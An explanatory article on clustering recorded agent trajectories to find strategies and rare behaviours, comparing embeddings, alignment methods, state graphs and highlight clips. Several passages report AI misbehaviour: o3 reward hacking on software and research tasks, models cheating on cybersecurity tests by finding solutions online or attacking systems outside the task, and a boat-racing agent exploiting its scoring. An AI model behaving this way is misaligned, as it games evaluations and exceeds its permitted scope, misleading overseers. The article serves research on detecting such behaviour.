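# Clustering agent trajectories to find distinct strategies and rare behaviors

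## What is trajectory clustering, and what is it for?

Trajectory clustering is a way to study how an artificial agent behaves by grouping similar recordings of its behavior. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a simulated robot, or a language model that edits code and runs commands. Each recording covers one attempt at a task. If the grouping works, each group shows one strategy, a pattern of behavior over many steps that recurs across attempts and differs from other ways of doing the task. Together, the groups show the agent's full set of strategies, or repertoire.

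People cluster trajectories mostly because there are too many to read. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 recorded runs of language-model agents from 21 public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). At one minute per run, one person would need almost three years of full-time work to read them all, and a minute is far too little for a long run. The usual shortcut is to check only whether the agent succeeded, which leaves out how it went about the task. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the security company Rival, lists some of what this misses: agents that quietly do more than anyone asked, faults that never raise an error, and the same useless step in thousands of separate runs.

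### The basic terms, in a game of hide-and-seek

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A game of hide-and-seek is enough to introduce it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two small teams into a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders try to stay out of sight, and the seekers try to keep them in view.

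Each player is an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. It can move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that the other team cannot move it. The agent's policy, here a neural network, is the rule for choosing its action in each situation. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step and that training is meant to increase. Hiders get +1 while no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. An episode is one complete game of 240 steps. During the first 40% of those steps, the seekers cannot move and no player receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

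A trajectory, which some papers call a trace, is the recorded sequence of states and actions in an episode. It includes where everyone and everything was at each step, and who pushed, grabbed or locked what. A segment is any consecutive piece of a trajectory, such as the 96 steps of preparation. The terms mean nearly the same thing for language-model agents. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "trajectory" to mean the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions during a test.

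The hide-and-seek agents were a self-play population, meaning that they learned by playing with and against one another, so their opponents improved as they did. They got no reward for touching boxes or ramps. As many as six strategies appeared in turn. At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to barricade themselves with boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in over ramps, and by about 110 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. By 380 million, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter, which the team named box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

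To follow all this, Baker and colleagues watched games and tracked hand-picked statistics, such as how far the boxes moved and how many the agents locked. They warned that such statistics can be ambiguous and that designing good ones will become difficult and resource-intensive in larger environments. Someone also has to suspect that boxes matter before deciding to measure them. Clustering is meant to require less of this foresight, but it always requires some.

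### Why the score does not identify the strategy

An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. Training pushes the return up, but changes in strategy often don't show up in it. For example, Baker and colleagues noted that the hiders' reward kept falling even after the hiders had discovered the defense against surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

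In a simple game from *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), three agents start in the middle of a flat map with three hills, all equally far away. Each agent earns reward by climbing any hill. The team ran the training 50 separate times, with episodes of 50 steps, and picked out two runs, A and B, that ended with similar returns. At the end of training, agent 1 did the same thing in both runs, but agents 0 and 2 went to different places in run A than in run B.

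The return misses this because three agents with three hills to choose from can end up in 27 arrangements, and a high return is compatible with all of them. Judged by the reward curves alone, A and B would look like the same result. The trajectories distinguish them, and the team's model, which was trained to describe behavior from trajectories without rewards, also showed which agents accounted for the difference.

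A game with three interchangeable hills is built to produce this outcome, but language-model agents show something similar on less artificial tasks. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 language models in four environments and reports that agents with similar success rates can follow different sequences of actions. It also found similarities in behavior between models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, that remained after controlling for success rate and model size.

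The return can still help tell strategies apart. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that their behavior clusters partly lined up with low, medium and high returns, even though the model had no access to the returns. But the return can't separate strategies that score the same, and it is less useful in games whose scoring is a poor guide to what happens in them. For that second reason, *Strategy Extraction in Single-Agent Games* (2023), a study of Pacman and a dungeon game, leaves out rewards and groups trajectories by the events in them, because a method that used rewards would depend on each game's reward scheme.

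### The four steps

Methods for clustering trajectories differ considerably in their details, but they share four steps. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) explains these steps using agents that command troops in the strategy game StarCraft II and have to capture an enemy command center.

1. Record the trajectories. For every step of every battle, Sequeira's team stored yes-or-no answers to a fixed list of questions about the battlefield and about what the agent's units were doing.
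2. Turn each trajectory into a description that a computer can compare with the others. Battles vary in length, so there is no simple way to line them up step by step. The team converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the trajectory. Some of the numbers reflect how often various conditions held, and others reflect which actions tended to follow which.
3. Group the trajectories whose descriptions are close together. Each group is a cluster. The team chose the number of clusters that gave the best-separated groups according to a standard score.
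4. Interpret each group. A cluster comes out of the computer as a list of members without a name. Here a program searched for logical formulas that fit the members, of the type "under condition C, the agent will eventually do A", and a viewer showed how the units moved.

The last step varies between systems. In Dar's system, a language model reads a small sample from each cluster and writes a label. In others, a person looks at a few members of a cluster.

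Suppose an analyst applies these steps to hide-and-seek and describes each episode by two numbers: how many boxes the hiders locked during preparation, and how far the ramps moved. Plain running and chasing scores near zero on both, fort building scores high on boxes, and ramp defense scores high on both, so the clusters match the strategies. But a seeker who surfs on a box changes neither number, since the surfing happens after preparation and the ramp stays where the hiders locked it. Those episodes land among the ramp-defense ones, and no grouping method can separate them, because neither number records the surfing.

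A cluster can contain parts of trajectories rather than whole ones. Dar clusters single steps, such as one message or one command, and can then treat a trajectory as a path from cluster to cluster. This makes small repeated faults easier to find, but each cluster represents only one kind of step, so someone still has to work out which steps make up a strategy.

### Rare, unexpected and distinctive behavior

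Much of the interest in clustering comes from the hope that it will find odd behavior. Behavior can be odd in several ways, and a method that is good at finding one kind may be bad at finding another.

A rare strategy is one that an agent uses in a small share of episodes, whether or not anyone expected it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, describes an example in o3, an OpenAI language model. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a task's scoring or setup instead of doing the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and said that it may have missed some. The behavior was rare there but not unforeseen, since METR had another model search the transcripts for cheating.

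An unexpected strategy, one that the analyst had not thought to look for, can be common. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats, and going the wrong way. Watching a few episodes is enough to discover a habit like that, without clustering. Box surfing was also unexpected, according to Quanta Magazine, although the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts.

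Distinctive behavior is much more frequent in one group of agents or tasks than in a comparison group. The stated target of *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is this kind of behavior, not actions that are rare overall. In one of its cases, a coding model looked up the stored history of a software project, which by mistake contained the answer. These lookups made up only 79 of 4,006 actions, but they stood out clearly when the model was compared with four others. Many distinctive behaviors are legitimate differences in strategy, and some bad behavior is not distinctive. For example, every model that AISI tested for cheating on its cybersecurity tasks attempted it at least some of the time, so cheating as such set none of them apart. However, the kinds of cheating varied widely between models, from searching the internet for solutions to attacking systems outside the task.

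Whether a behavior is rare, distinctive or normal depends on the set of episodes you look at. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. Reward hacking is therefore rare on HCAST, distinctive of RE-Bench, and normal for o3 on that one task.

### Whose episodes are in the pool?

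If all the trajectories come from one trained agent, as in Sequeira and colleagues' study of a StarCraft agent, the clusters describe the different ways that agent behaves. It may attack head-on in some battles and go around a barrier in others, depending on the conditions.

When the trajectories come from a population of agents, the clusters may separate agents instead. In the three-hill game, each agent's trajectories across the 50 training runs fell into three prominent clusters. The runs had produced agents with different fixed preferences among the hills, so the clusters reflected differences between runs, not a single trained agent switching hills from episode to episode.

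Pooling checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training, adds another source of variety. In the three-hill game, Omidshafiei and colleagues saved 25,000 trajectories throughout training. One cluster contained early episodes, from before the agents had settled on any hill. It would be a mistake to list this stage of learning among the finished agents' strategies. But checkpoints are the right data for studying how behavior develops. In a two-agent game from the same paper, the pair settled into a single joint behavior in one training run and switched back and forth between two in another. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues a similar aim by having a language model summarize trajectories batch by batch and look for new strategies.

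Researchers can also cluster the agents themselves. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) groups 126 combinations of a language model and the software framework around it, describing each by its median behavior over hundreds of coding runs. The median is a stable summary of what an agent typically does, but it barely reflects anything the agent does in only one run out of fifty, so this kind of clustering is of little use for finding rare strategies.

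Even when the clustering is done on single runs, someone has to decide how to treat the small clusters. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which a program clustered the final answers of an agent that decides on access requests into one cluster of 58 answers, one of 37, and three with a single answer each. The analysis treated those three as negligible, and they may well have been, but their size alone is not enough to show that.

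A state graph maps how an agent moves between groups of similar states, and highlights are a few clips chosen to represent the agent. Does clustering trajectories reveal rare or unexpected behavior that these two methods miss, or does it merge that behavior into the common behavior around it?

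## What can it show that state graphs and highlights hide?

State graphs and highlights make an agent's behavior quick to review by splitting episodes into single moves or short clips. This can hide strategies, because a strategy runs over many steps.

### Building a state graph

An agent may meet millions of states, too many to draw. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce them to an abstract policy graph. They first sort the recorded states by the action the policy takes in them. They then split each group on the feature that most changes the agent's expected future reward, and repeat this until no feature changes it by more than a set threshold. Each final group becomes a node. The number on the arrow from node A to node B is the share of recorded moves out of A that led to B.

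The graphs can be very compact. Topin and Veloso tried the method on a simulated workshop, where an agent builds an item out of parts that may need other parts first. The largest version had more than a billion states, but the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

In other versions, people decide what counts as the same situation. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) describe each state with yes-or-no statements written by a person, then count the moves between states. They point out that making an explanation easy to understand tends to conflict with keeping it faithful to the agent.

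To get the probability of a route through a state graph, you multiply the probabilities along its arrows. This is valid only if the next node depends on the current node and not on how the agent got there (the Markov assumption). Topin and Veloso state this assumption openly and measured how well their graphs predicted the agent's later actions. The predictions were always correct when every action had a certain outcome, but when outcomes were partly random, they got gradually worse the further ahead they went. This was a fairly easy test, because each graph described a single policy that always does the same thing in the same state.

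### A thousand episodes with two forks

Suppose that an agent goes left or right around an obstacle, the two routes rejoin at a junction, and then the agent goes up or down. Someone records 1,000 episodes and draws the graph. Of the 1,000 episodes, 505 go left and 505 go down, so the graph gives 50.5% for left and 50.5% for down. Multiplying along the arrows gives these shares:

| Route | Episodes | True share | Share implied by the graph |
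|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 495 | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Right, then down | 495 | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Left, then down | 10 | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| Right, then up | 0 | 0.0% | 24.5% |

Every number on the graph is correct, but the graph makes the agent look as if it makes two independent random choices, each with even odds. It hides the two strategies that make up 99% of the episodes, makes a route that never happened look common, and makes the rare route look like the most common one.

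This is also why you can't reliably find odd runs by computing each run's probability under the graph and reading the least probable ones. Dar did this with language-model agents that check security warnings in code. In the least probable runs, the agent had looked in unusual places, such as test files and configuration, and most of these runs ended in a correct decision. In the example with the forks, the same search would rank left-down as the most ordinary route.

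A list of whole trajectories keeps the difference because each entry contains both turns. Ten entries go left and then down, and none goes right and then up. Whether a clustering method puts those ten in their own group depends on how it compares trajectories and how it handles small groups.

Graphs can still show some rare strategies. If the ten episodes had gone through a room that no other episode entered, the graph would have a node for that room, with a 1% arrow leading to it. But people often remove rare arrows to make a graph readable. The more detailed graphs in Dar's report leave out transitions seen fewer than 80 times, except for each node's strongest arrow in and out.

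Companies use the same kind of graph to study how orders and invoices move through an office, and the trouble with simplifying these graphs is well known in that field. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, van der Aalst (2019) generated 10,000 cases from a process he had designed. They followed 1,159 different sequences, 30% of which occurred only once. The full graph was hard to read and showed loops between activities that never happened twice in the same case. When he removed as many arrows as the software allowed, two commercial programs drew different graphs from the same data, and both were misleading. He also warns that the uncommon sequences, which a simplified graph leaves out, are likely to cause most of the problems a company wants to find.

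### When the graph is wrong about routes

In those thousand episodes, the agent goes down after 2% of left turns and after every right turn. With this many episodes, that difference can't be luck. At least one of three things must be true: more than one policy played the episodes, the choice of action depends on more than the current state, or the junction isn't exactly the same state after a left turn as after a right turn. Otherwise, the chance of going down would be the same after either turn, and left-down really would make up about a quarter of the episodes.

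If an agent has memory, its choice at the junction can depend on the route it took. A language-model agent, for example, normally has the record of its earlier steps in its context when it chooses the next one.

The episodes may also come from more than one policy. Suppose policy A always goes left, then goes up 98% of the time and down 2%, while policy B always goes right and then down. About 500 episodes of each would give the numbers in the table, although neither policy has memory. A separate graph for each policy would be accurate. The error comes from combining them in one graph, which is easy to do with episodes from a self-play population or a pool of checkpoints.

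Or the graph may merge states that are different for the agent. Perhaps there is a key on the left route, and the agent picks it up in 495 of 505 episodes. It then goes up if it has the key and down if it doesn't. This policy has no memory, but if the nodes record only the agent's position, episodes with and without the key pass through the same node.

*Modelling sequences and temporal networks with dynamic community structures* found that steps before the current one mattered in all four of its real data sets. These were flight itineraries, taxi movements, the text of *War and Peace* and a list of passwords, so none came from an AI agent.

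Dar's results on language-model agents are more favorable to graphs. Four models judged 2,737 warnings in 10,515 runs, and Dar sorted their steps into 29 behaviors. Knowing the current behavior reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Also knowing the previous behavior reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. So for these agents, a graph whose arrows depend only on the current behavior describes a typical next step almost as well as one that also uses earlier behaviors.

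This result is less reassuring about rare strategies, because 0.02 bits is an average over all steps. A dependence of one bit at one step in fifty would give the same average. The figure also covers only one extra step back, while the fork that explains a choice may be ten steps earlier.

Analysts can at least test a graph before they rely on it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) compares the ordinary graph with one that also uses the previous step, and penalizes the larger graph for its extra parameters. In simulations, this comparison flagged all 15 data sets in which the previous step mattered. A simpler check, based only on how long successful runs took, flagged none of them. Together, the two checks accepted all 30 data sets in which the previous step was irrelevant. The episodes with the forks would fail the test. When a graph fails, the paper advises splitting the traces into more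 uniform sets, describing the steps better or using a richer model.

Another remedy is to put some history into the nodes. *Concise network models of memory dynamics reveal explainable patterns in path data* describes networks with nodes such as "at the junction, having come from the left". Nodes like these would make the graph of the forks exact. *GraphACM* (2026), which merges repeated runs of language-model agents into one graph, defines a state partly by what the agent has learned so far.

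*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to decide how much history to keep. The algorithm starts with a tree in which each history has its own branch, then merges nodes when the behavior that follows them is similar. The junction would stay split into separate nodes, because what follows a left turn is so different from what follows a right turn.

Including this history makes the graph bigger. With 29 behaviors, there are 841 possible pairs and 24,389 possible triples, and rarer histories have fewer episodes showing what follows them. A graph that kept all of the history would be the full set of trajectories, which someone would still have to group to make readable.

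### How highlights work

Highlights avoid the problem of false routes, since every clip shows something that really happened. The difficulty is choosing the clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose them by how much is at stake. Many trained agents have an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward they will get if they take action a in state s and follow their policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

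I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

If the best action in a state is worth 500 points and the worst is worth 100, the state's importance is 400. In Pac-Man, the game that Amir and Amir used, important states include those where a ghost is very close. Their program ran 50 games and kept clips of the five most important states, replacing the least important clip whenever it found a more important state. Each clip was 40 steps long so that viewers could see the context.

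The result can be five clips of nearly the same escape, so Amir and Amir made a second version. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the collection and replaces that state if the new one is more important. This lets a less dramatic but different moment stay in the collection.

To test the method, they trained three Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two players at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with highlights as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant in only one of the three pairings. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice on the hardest pairing were 4.2 times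 as high with the diverse version as with the original. The original is still a standard point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

These experiments are good evidence that highlights help people judge how skilled an agent is. But the participants only had to say which player was better, and the average score would have shown that too. Nobody asked them to describe the players' strategies or to notice a rare one.

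### What the clips leave out

Importance is low wherever the options are about equally good, as they often are when an agent chooses between two strategies. Amir and Amir give the example of a driver in a city, where the choice of turn isn't important if taking the next one leads to a similar arrival time. Likewise, if all four routes in the example with the forks earn the same reward, both forks have zero importance. The clips would then show other moments, and the agent's routes might appear only by accident.

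A strategy can also consist of many individually unimportant steps. In one case from Dar's report, an agent worked out the same unchanging fact about a company's systems from scratch in every run. No single run failed or cost much, so no moment stood out as a highlight, but clustering these steps made the waste visible.

Highlights also don't show how often each behavior occurs. One clip each of left-up, right-down and left-down would make the three look equally common. Amir and Amir acknowledge this, and say that a summary should convey how likely its states are, so that viewers don't give single events too much or too little weight. Random clips do reflect frequency, on average, but they are a poor way to find rare behavior, because five randomly chosen episodes have less than a 5% chance of including a strategy that the agent uses 1% of the time. The diverse version of highlights is more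 likely to include an unusual moment, but gives even less idea of how often such moments occur.

Importance can also be measured over whole episodes. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiply the importance of each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then average the result over the trajectory. They tried this on a simulated lunar lander, with trajectories from all stages of training. The five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. When they ranked by the gap between actions alone, the top five had an average reward of 117 and all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

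The new score is clearly better at finding good landings, but the top five may all use the same strategy, and a rare way of landing badly will be far down the list. The ranking is also of little use for an agent that has finished training, because most of its trajectories are about equally good. For such agents, Clifford F and colleagues suggest looking for a few critical states within one trajectory, which is close to what highlights already do. Clustering doesn't depend on differences in quality, so it can separate two equally good ways of landing.

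### What graphs and highlights do better

An average over an episode can hide a single important step. If one step in a 300-step episode has an importance of 100 and the rest have 1, the average is 1.33, so the episode ranks below an uneventful one with 1.5 at every step. Highlights would pick out the critical step. Clustering has the same weakness as the average if its embeddings are averaged over whole episodes, since one disastrous command among 300 ordinary ones hardly changes the result.

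Such moments seem to matter for language-model agents. *CARL* (2025) measured how much the final reward varied with the choice made at each step, for an agent that answers questions by searching the web, and found large differences between steps. But language-model agents usually don't have Q-values, so finding their critical steps takes extra work, such as trying several actions at the same point and comparing the outcomes.

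Graphs are quicker to read than clusters. Dar draws each of his four models as a graph with only eight nodes, and the arrows make some differences obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 tended to consult a tool for vulnerability patterns just before reaching a verdict, which the two Gemini models rarely did. Gemini 2.5 Pro often went from recovering from one error to recovering from another. To learn as much from clusters of whole runs, someone would have to open several runs in each cluster and work out what they had in common.

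Another option is to cluster the trajectories first and then draw a graph for each cluster. In the example with the forks, this helps even if the clustering is imperfect. Suppose it puts the ten left-down episodes in with the 495 left-up ones. The graph for that cluster would correctly show every episode going left and then 2% of them going down. The rare route would be visible again, unless someone removed its arrow for being too thin.

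## How are two trajectories compared?

To group trajectories, a program computes the distance between any two of them from their descriptions. The choice of description therefore determines which strategies the program can distinguish, as the box-surfing example showed.

Suppose a coding agent completes two short runs. In the first, the untested run, the agent reads the code, runs the tests, edits the code and submits it. In the second, the tested run, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and submits. Both runs contain the same four actions, but in the untested run the agent submits a change it never tested.

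### Counting events

The simplest description is a list of how often each event occurred. Sequeira and colleagues use a version in which later events count for less:

ψ(f) = Σ γ^t · f(t), summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here f(t) is 1 if the event or condition f is present at step t and 0 if it isn't, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is a plain count, so the untested and tested runs get the same values. With γ = 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the one before. The edit then contributes 0.81 in the untested run and 0.90 in the tested run, while the test contributes 0.90 in the untested run and 0.81 in the tested run.

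The discount recovers a little information about order, but it mixes up how often something happened with when it happened. One event at t = 0 contributes 1, and two events at t = 6 and t = 7 contribute 0.53 + 0.48, which is almost the same. An event at t = 50 adds only 0.005, so an odd move near the end of a long episode would hardly affect the comparison. Raising γ toward 1 fixes that but loses the information about timing.

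### Scoring which event follows which

The Sequence Graph Transform (SGT), from Ranjan, Ebrahimi and Paynabar (2016), in *Sequence Graph Transform (SGT)*, describes a sequence by its ordered pairs of events. For events u and v, it finds every case in which v comes somewhere after u, and averages a score that shrinks with the gap between them:

ψ(u, v) = (sum of e^(−κ · gap) over all such cases) / (number of cases)

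The constant κ sets how fast the score shrinks. With κ = 1, neighboring events score 0.37, events two steps apart score 0.14, and events three steps apart score 0.05. A pair that never occurs gets zero. This is how the two descriptions treat the coding runs:

| Number in the description | Untested run | Tested run |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, plain count | 1 | 1 |
| Tests, plain count | 1 | 1 |
| Edits, discounted (γ = 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
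| Tests, discounted (γ = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SGT, edit then test (κ = 1) | 0 | 0.37 |
| SGT, test then edit (κ = 1) | 0.37 | 0 |
| SGT, edit then submit (κ = 1) | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| SGT, test then submit (κ = 1) | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The zero for "edit then test" distinguishes the untested run. The same omission is much harder to see in a longer run because the score is an average. Suppose an agent edits and tests 20 times in alternation and then submits. If it skips only the last test, no score in the description changes by more than 0.014, and the score for "edit then test" even rises from 0.040 to 0.042.

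Researchers also have to decide whether length should affect the comparison. Ranjan and colleagues give the example of two login sessions. In one, a user mistypes a password, tries again and opens their mail. In the other, somebody enters passwords over and over. The patterns are similar, but the length of the second session suggests that it may be an attack. The formula above is sensitive to length. Multiplying it by the sequence's length largely removes this effect, which makes sense when comparing, for example, how people browse a news site in short and long visits.

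Ranjan and colleagues tested SGT on artificial sequences whose true groups they knew. It beat simple models of one-step transitions, and the closest competitor took more than six times as long. When the groups had many patterns in common, counting single events worked better than counting longer runs of consecutive events.

SGT also gets large quickly, because it needs a number for every ordered pair. In StarCraft II, many facts are true at each step, so Sequeira and colleagues extended the method to pairs of facts. With 50 yes-or-no questions, there are 100 possible answers and 10,000 ordered pairs of answers. They found no advantage in computing every pair. Their final description uses SGT for what the agent's units did and discounted counts for battlefield conditions, which gave better-separated clusters with less computation.

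Before clustering, they rescaled every number so that its lowest value across all battles became 0 and its highest became 1. This can make rare behavior easier to detect. If a pattern occurs in only one battle, that battle gets a 1 and the others get a 0, so the difference is as large as it can be for a common pattern. But a single extreme battle can make the rest look nearly identical on that number. If one battle has a count of 100 and the others have 0, 1 or 2, the others end up within 0.02 of each other.

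### Lining up two sequences

Another approach is to match the steps of one trajectory with those of another. Dynamic time warping does this for trajectories that follow a similar course at different speeds. It allows one step in a trajectory to match several steps in the other, and looks for the matching with the lowest total cost. If d(a, b) is the distance between two single steps, the program fills in a grid with the rule

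D(i, j) = d(a_i, b_j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

and the last cell contains the distance between the trajectories. For example, an agent that moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and one that waits first and moves through 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 have a distance of zero. This is useful if the pause was an accident. If waiting was the strategy, as it might be for a hider in hide-and-seek, this method erases it.

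Dynamic time warping matches trajectories from start to finish. The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA and proteins, looks for the best matching stretch and ignores everything else. It adds points for each match, subtracts points for mismatches and for skipped events (gaps), and starts again from zero whenever the score would become negative:

H(i, j) = the largest of:

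- 0
- H(i−1, j−1) + s if the two events match, or H(i−1, j−1) + d if they don't (d is negative)
- H(i, j−1) − g
- H(i−1, j) − g

Suppose a match adds 2 points and a gap subtracts 1. One Pacman game goes "power-up, dot, ghost" and another goes "power-up, ghost". The score is 2 for the power-up, minus 1 for skipping the dot, plus 2 for the ghost, for a total of 3. If Pacman eats two dots between the power-up and the ghost in the first game, the score falls to zero before the ghost, and the algorithm no longer connects the two events.

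Penalizing gaps would be a poor way to find strategies in Pacman, where an agent may eat several dots between picking up a power-up and killing a ghost. *Strategy Extraction in Single-Agent Games* therefore drops the penalty. It also gives more weight to events typical of success, which it identifies by comparing games in which the agent achieved a goal with games in which a randomly moving agent didn't. If the agent picks up a power-up in 100% of the first set and 20% of the second, that event gets a weight of 0.8.

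Before matching, the method removes events with a weight below 0.1, which can discard a rare strategy. An event that occurs in 8% of the successful games and 1% of the random games has a weight of 0.07, so the method removes it. The method would keep the event if it never occurred in the random games, because such events automatically get a weight of 1. The matching also misses any maneuver that only one of the two games contains, because it outputs only what they have in common.

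Alignment can also be slow, because 10,000 trajectories form almost 50 million pairs. *Strategy Extraction in Single-Agent Games* first groups trajectories by the events they contain, then compares only the shortest trajectory in each group with the others.

### Letting a network write the description

All of these methods require someone to choose the events or measurements first. An autoencoder instead learns a description from the recordings, using two neural networks. The encoder turns a trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the decoder produces an approximation of the trajectory from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the approximation as close as possible to the original, typically by reducing the average squared difference between them. After training, the list of numbers serves as the trajectory's embedding.

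The list is too short to hold everything, so the encoder learns to keep whatever reduces the average error most. On a game screen, that may be a large moving background rather than the small key the agent just picked up. Rare behavior is also at a disadvantage. If 1% of the trajectories show an odd strategy and are about as hard to rebuild as the others, they account for only about 1% of the error, so using some of the numbers to record what makes them odd would barely reduce the average error.

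When the agent is a neural network, its internal signals can describe its trajectories. Remman and Lekkas (2024) tried this in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. They ran a trained policy from 100 starting points and recorded the output of the 64 units in its second-to-last layer at every step, so each trajectory became a path through a 64-dimensional space.

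The policy computes its action directly from those 64 numbers, so situations it treats alike tend to have similar numbers even if the car is in different places. The numbers leave out anything the policy ignores, including side effects an analyst may care about. They are also hard to compare across agents, because a unit in one network generally has no counterpart in another. Outsiders usually can't see the internal signals of a commercial language model.

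### Could one policy have produced both?

Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that similarity is often the wrong criterion. Two trajectories can look alike although very different policies produced them, and ordinary clustering may end up sorting them by environment or task. Their alternative is to ask how likely a trajectory's actions are under a given policy π:

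log-likelihood = Σ log π(a_t | s_t), summed over all steps t

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action in the recorded state. Trajectories belong together if a single policy makes all of them likely. The probabilities of chance events in the environment don't affect the comparison, because they are the same for every policy.

This measure is much more sensitive to a single odd action than an average is. If a policy gives most recorded actions a probability of 0.9, each of them lowers the sum by about 0.1. An action with a probability of 0.001 lowers it by 6.9, the same amount as about 66 of those actions combined.

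If policies always take the same action in the same state, two trajectories with different actions in a shared state can't come from the same policy, so they conflict. In the example with the two forks, any two of the three routes conflict at one fork or the other, provided the junction is the same state on both sides. A consistent grouping therefore needs three policies, and the ten rare episodes get their own group. Two trajectories that never pass through the same state can't conflict, so this test can't determine whether they belong together. Hu and colleagues show that several groupings can fit equally well, and that finding one belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method that always works.

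### Describing actions in words

Embedding models can turn the text and commands that language-model agents produce directly into numbers. But raw text is full of task details. Zhong and colleagues point out that two agents looking for a function in different software projects may have embeddings that are far apart only because the projects use different names. They first have a language model summarize each action, so that both become something like "search for relevant function definition", and then embed the summaries.

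Which behaviors can be told apart now depends on how the summaries are worded. If a summary says "edits a file" both when an agent repairs a program and when it changes the test that the program has to pass, cheating and honest work get the same description. But naming the file reintroduces details of the task.

### Whole episodes or segments?

Suppose a robot normally walks upright, but in one 300-step episode it leans over by 30 degrees for 10 steps. This changes the episode's average lean by only 1 degree. If the average already varies by 2 degrees between ordinary episodes, comparing these averages won't reveal the lean. Comparing 10-step segments will, because the segment where the robot leans differs from the others by the full 30 degrees.

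Comparing segments also reveals behavior that otherwise dissimilar episodes share. *Trajectory Clustering* (Lee, Han and Whang, 2007) illustrates this with five paths that run side by side for a while and then go off in different directions. A program that compares them from end to end misses the part they share, because the whole paths aren't similar. The paper was concerned with hurricanes and wild animals, but the same problem arises when an agent uses one trick in many different games.

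Splitting an episode into segments loses the connection between its distant parts. For example, cutting the two-fork episodes at the junction hides the rare route from left to down, as the state graph did. It can make sense to cluster both segments and whole episodes, since segments suit strategies that are odd at one moment but miss those that are odd only as a combination.

### Where to cut

The easiest way to get segments is to cut every trajectory into windows of a fixed length. A 300-step episode gives 15 windows of 20 steps. A 10-step maneuver may then be split between two windows, with 5 steps in each, and make up only a quarter of either one. Overlapping windows that start every 10 steps ensure that at least one window contains the whole maneuver. But this produces 29 windows, most steps appear twice, and a single maneuver can look like two similar events. The right window length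 also depends on how long the maneuver is, which is hard to know in advance if the behavior is unexpected.

Lee and colleagues' TRACLUS method cuts a path where its direction changes. It replaces the path with a series of straight lines and scores each line on its length and on how far the real path departs from it in position and angle, with lower scores being better. It extends a line point by point as long as the line scores lower than the original path, then cuts and starts a new line. This shortcut doesn't always find the best cuts, but about 80% of its solutions also appeared among the exact solutions.

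TRACLUS then compares segments by adding up three distances, based on how far apart they are sideways, how far they are shifted lengthwise, and how much their directions differ. For angles up to 90 degrees, the direction distance is the length of the shorter segment times the sine of the angle, which makes short segments look alike. An 80-degree swerve adds 9.8 to the total if the shorter segment has a length of 10, but only 0.98 if its length is 1. Lee and colleagues noticed that very short segments can link groups that are far apart, and found that making segments 20–30% longer generally improved the clusters. That is reasonable for hurricanes, but it makes a brief odd maneuver harder to find, because a longer segment is more likely to span the maneuver and hide it.

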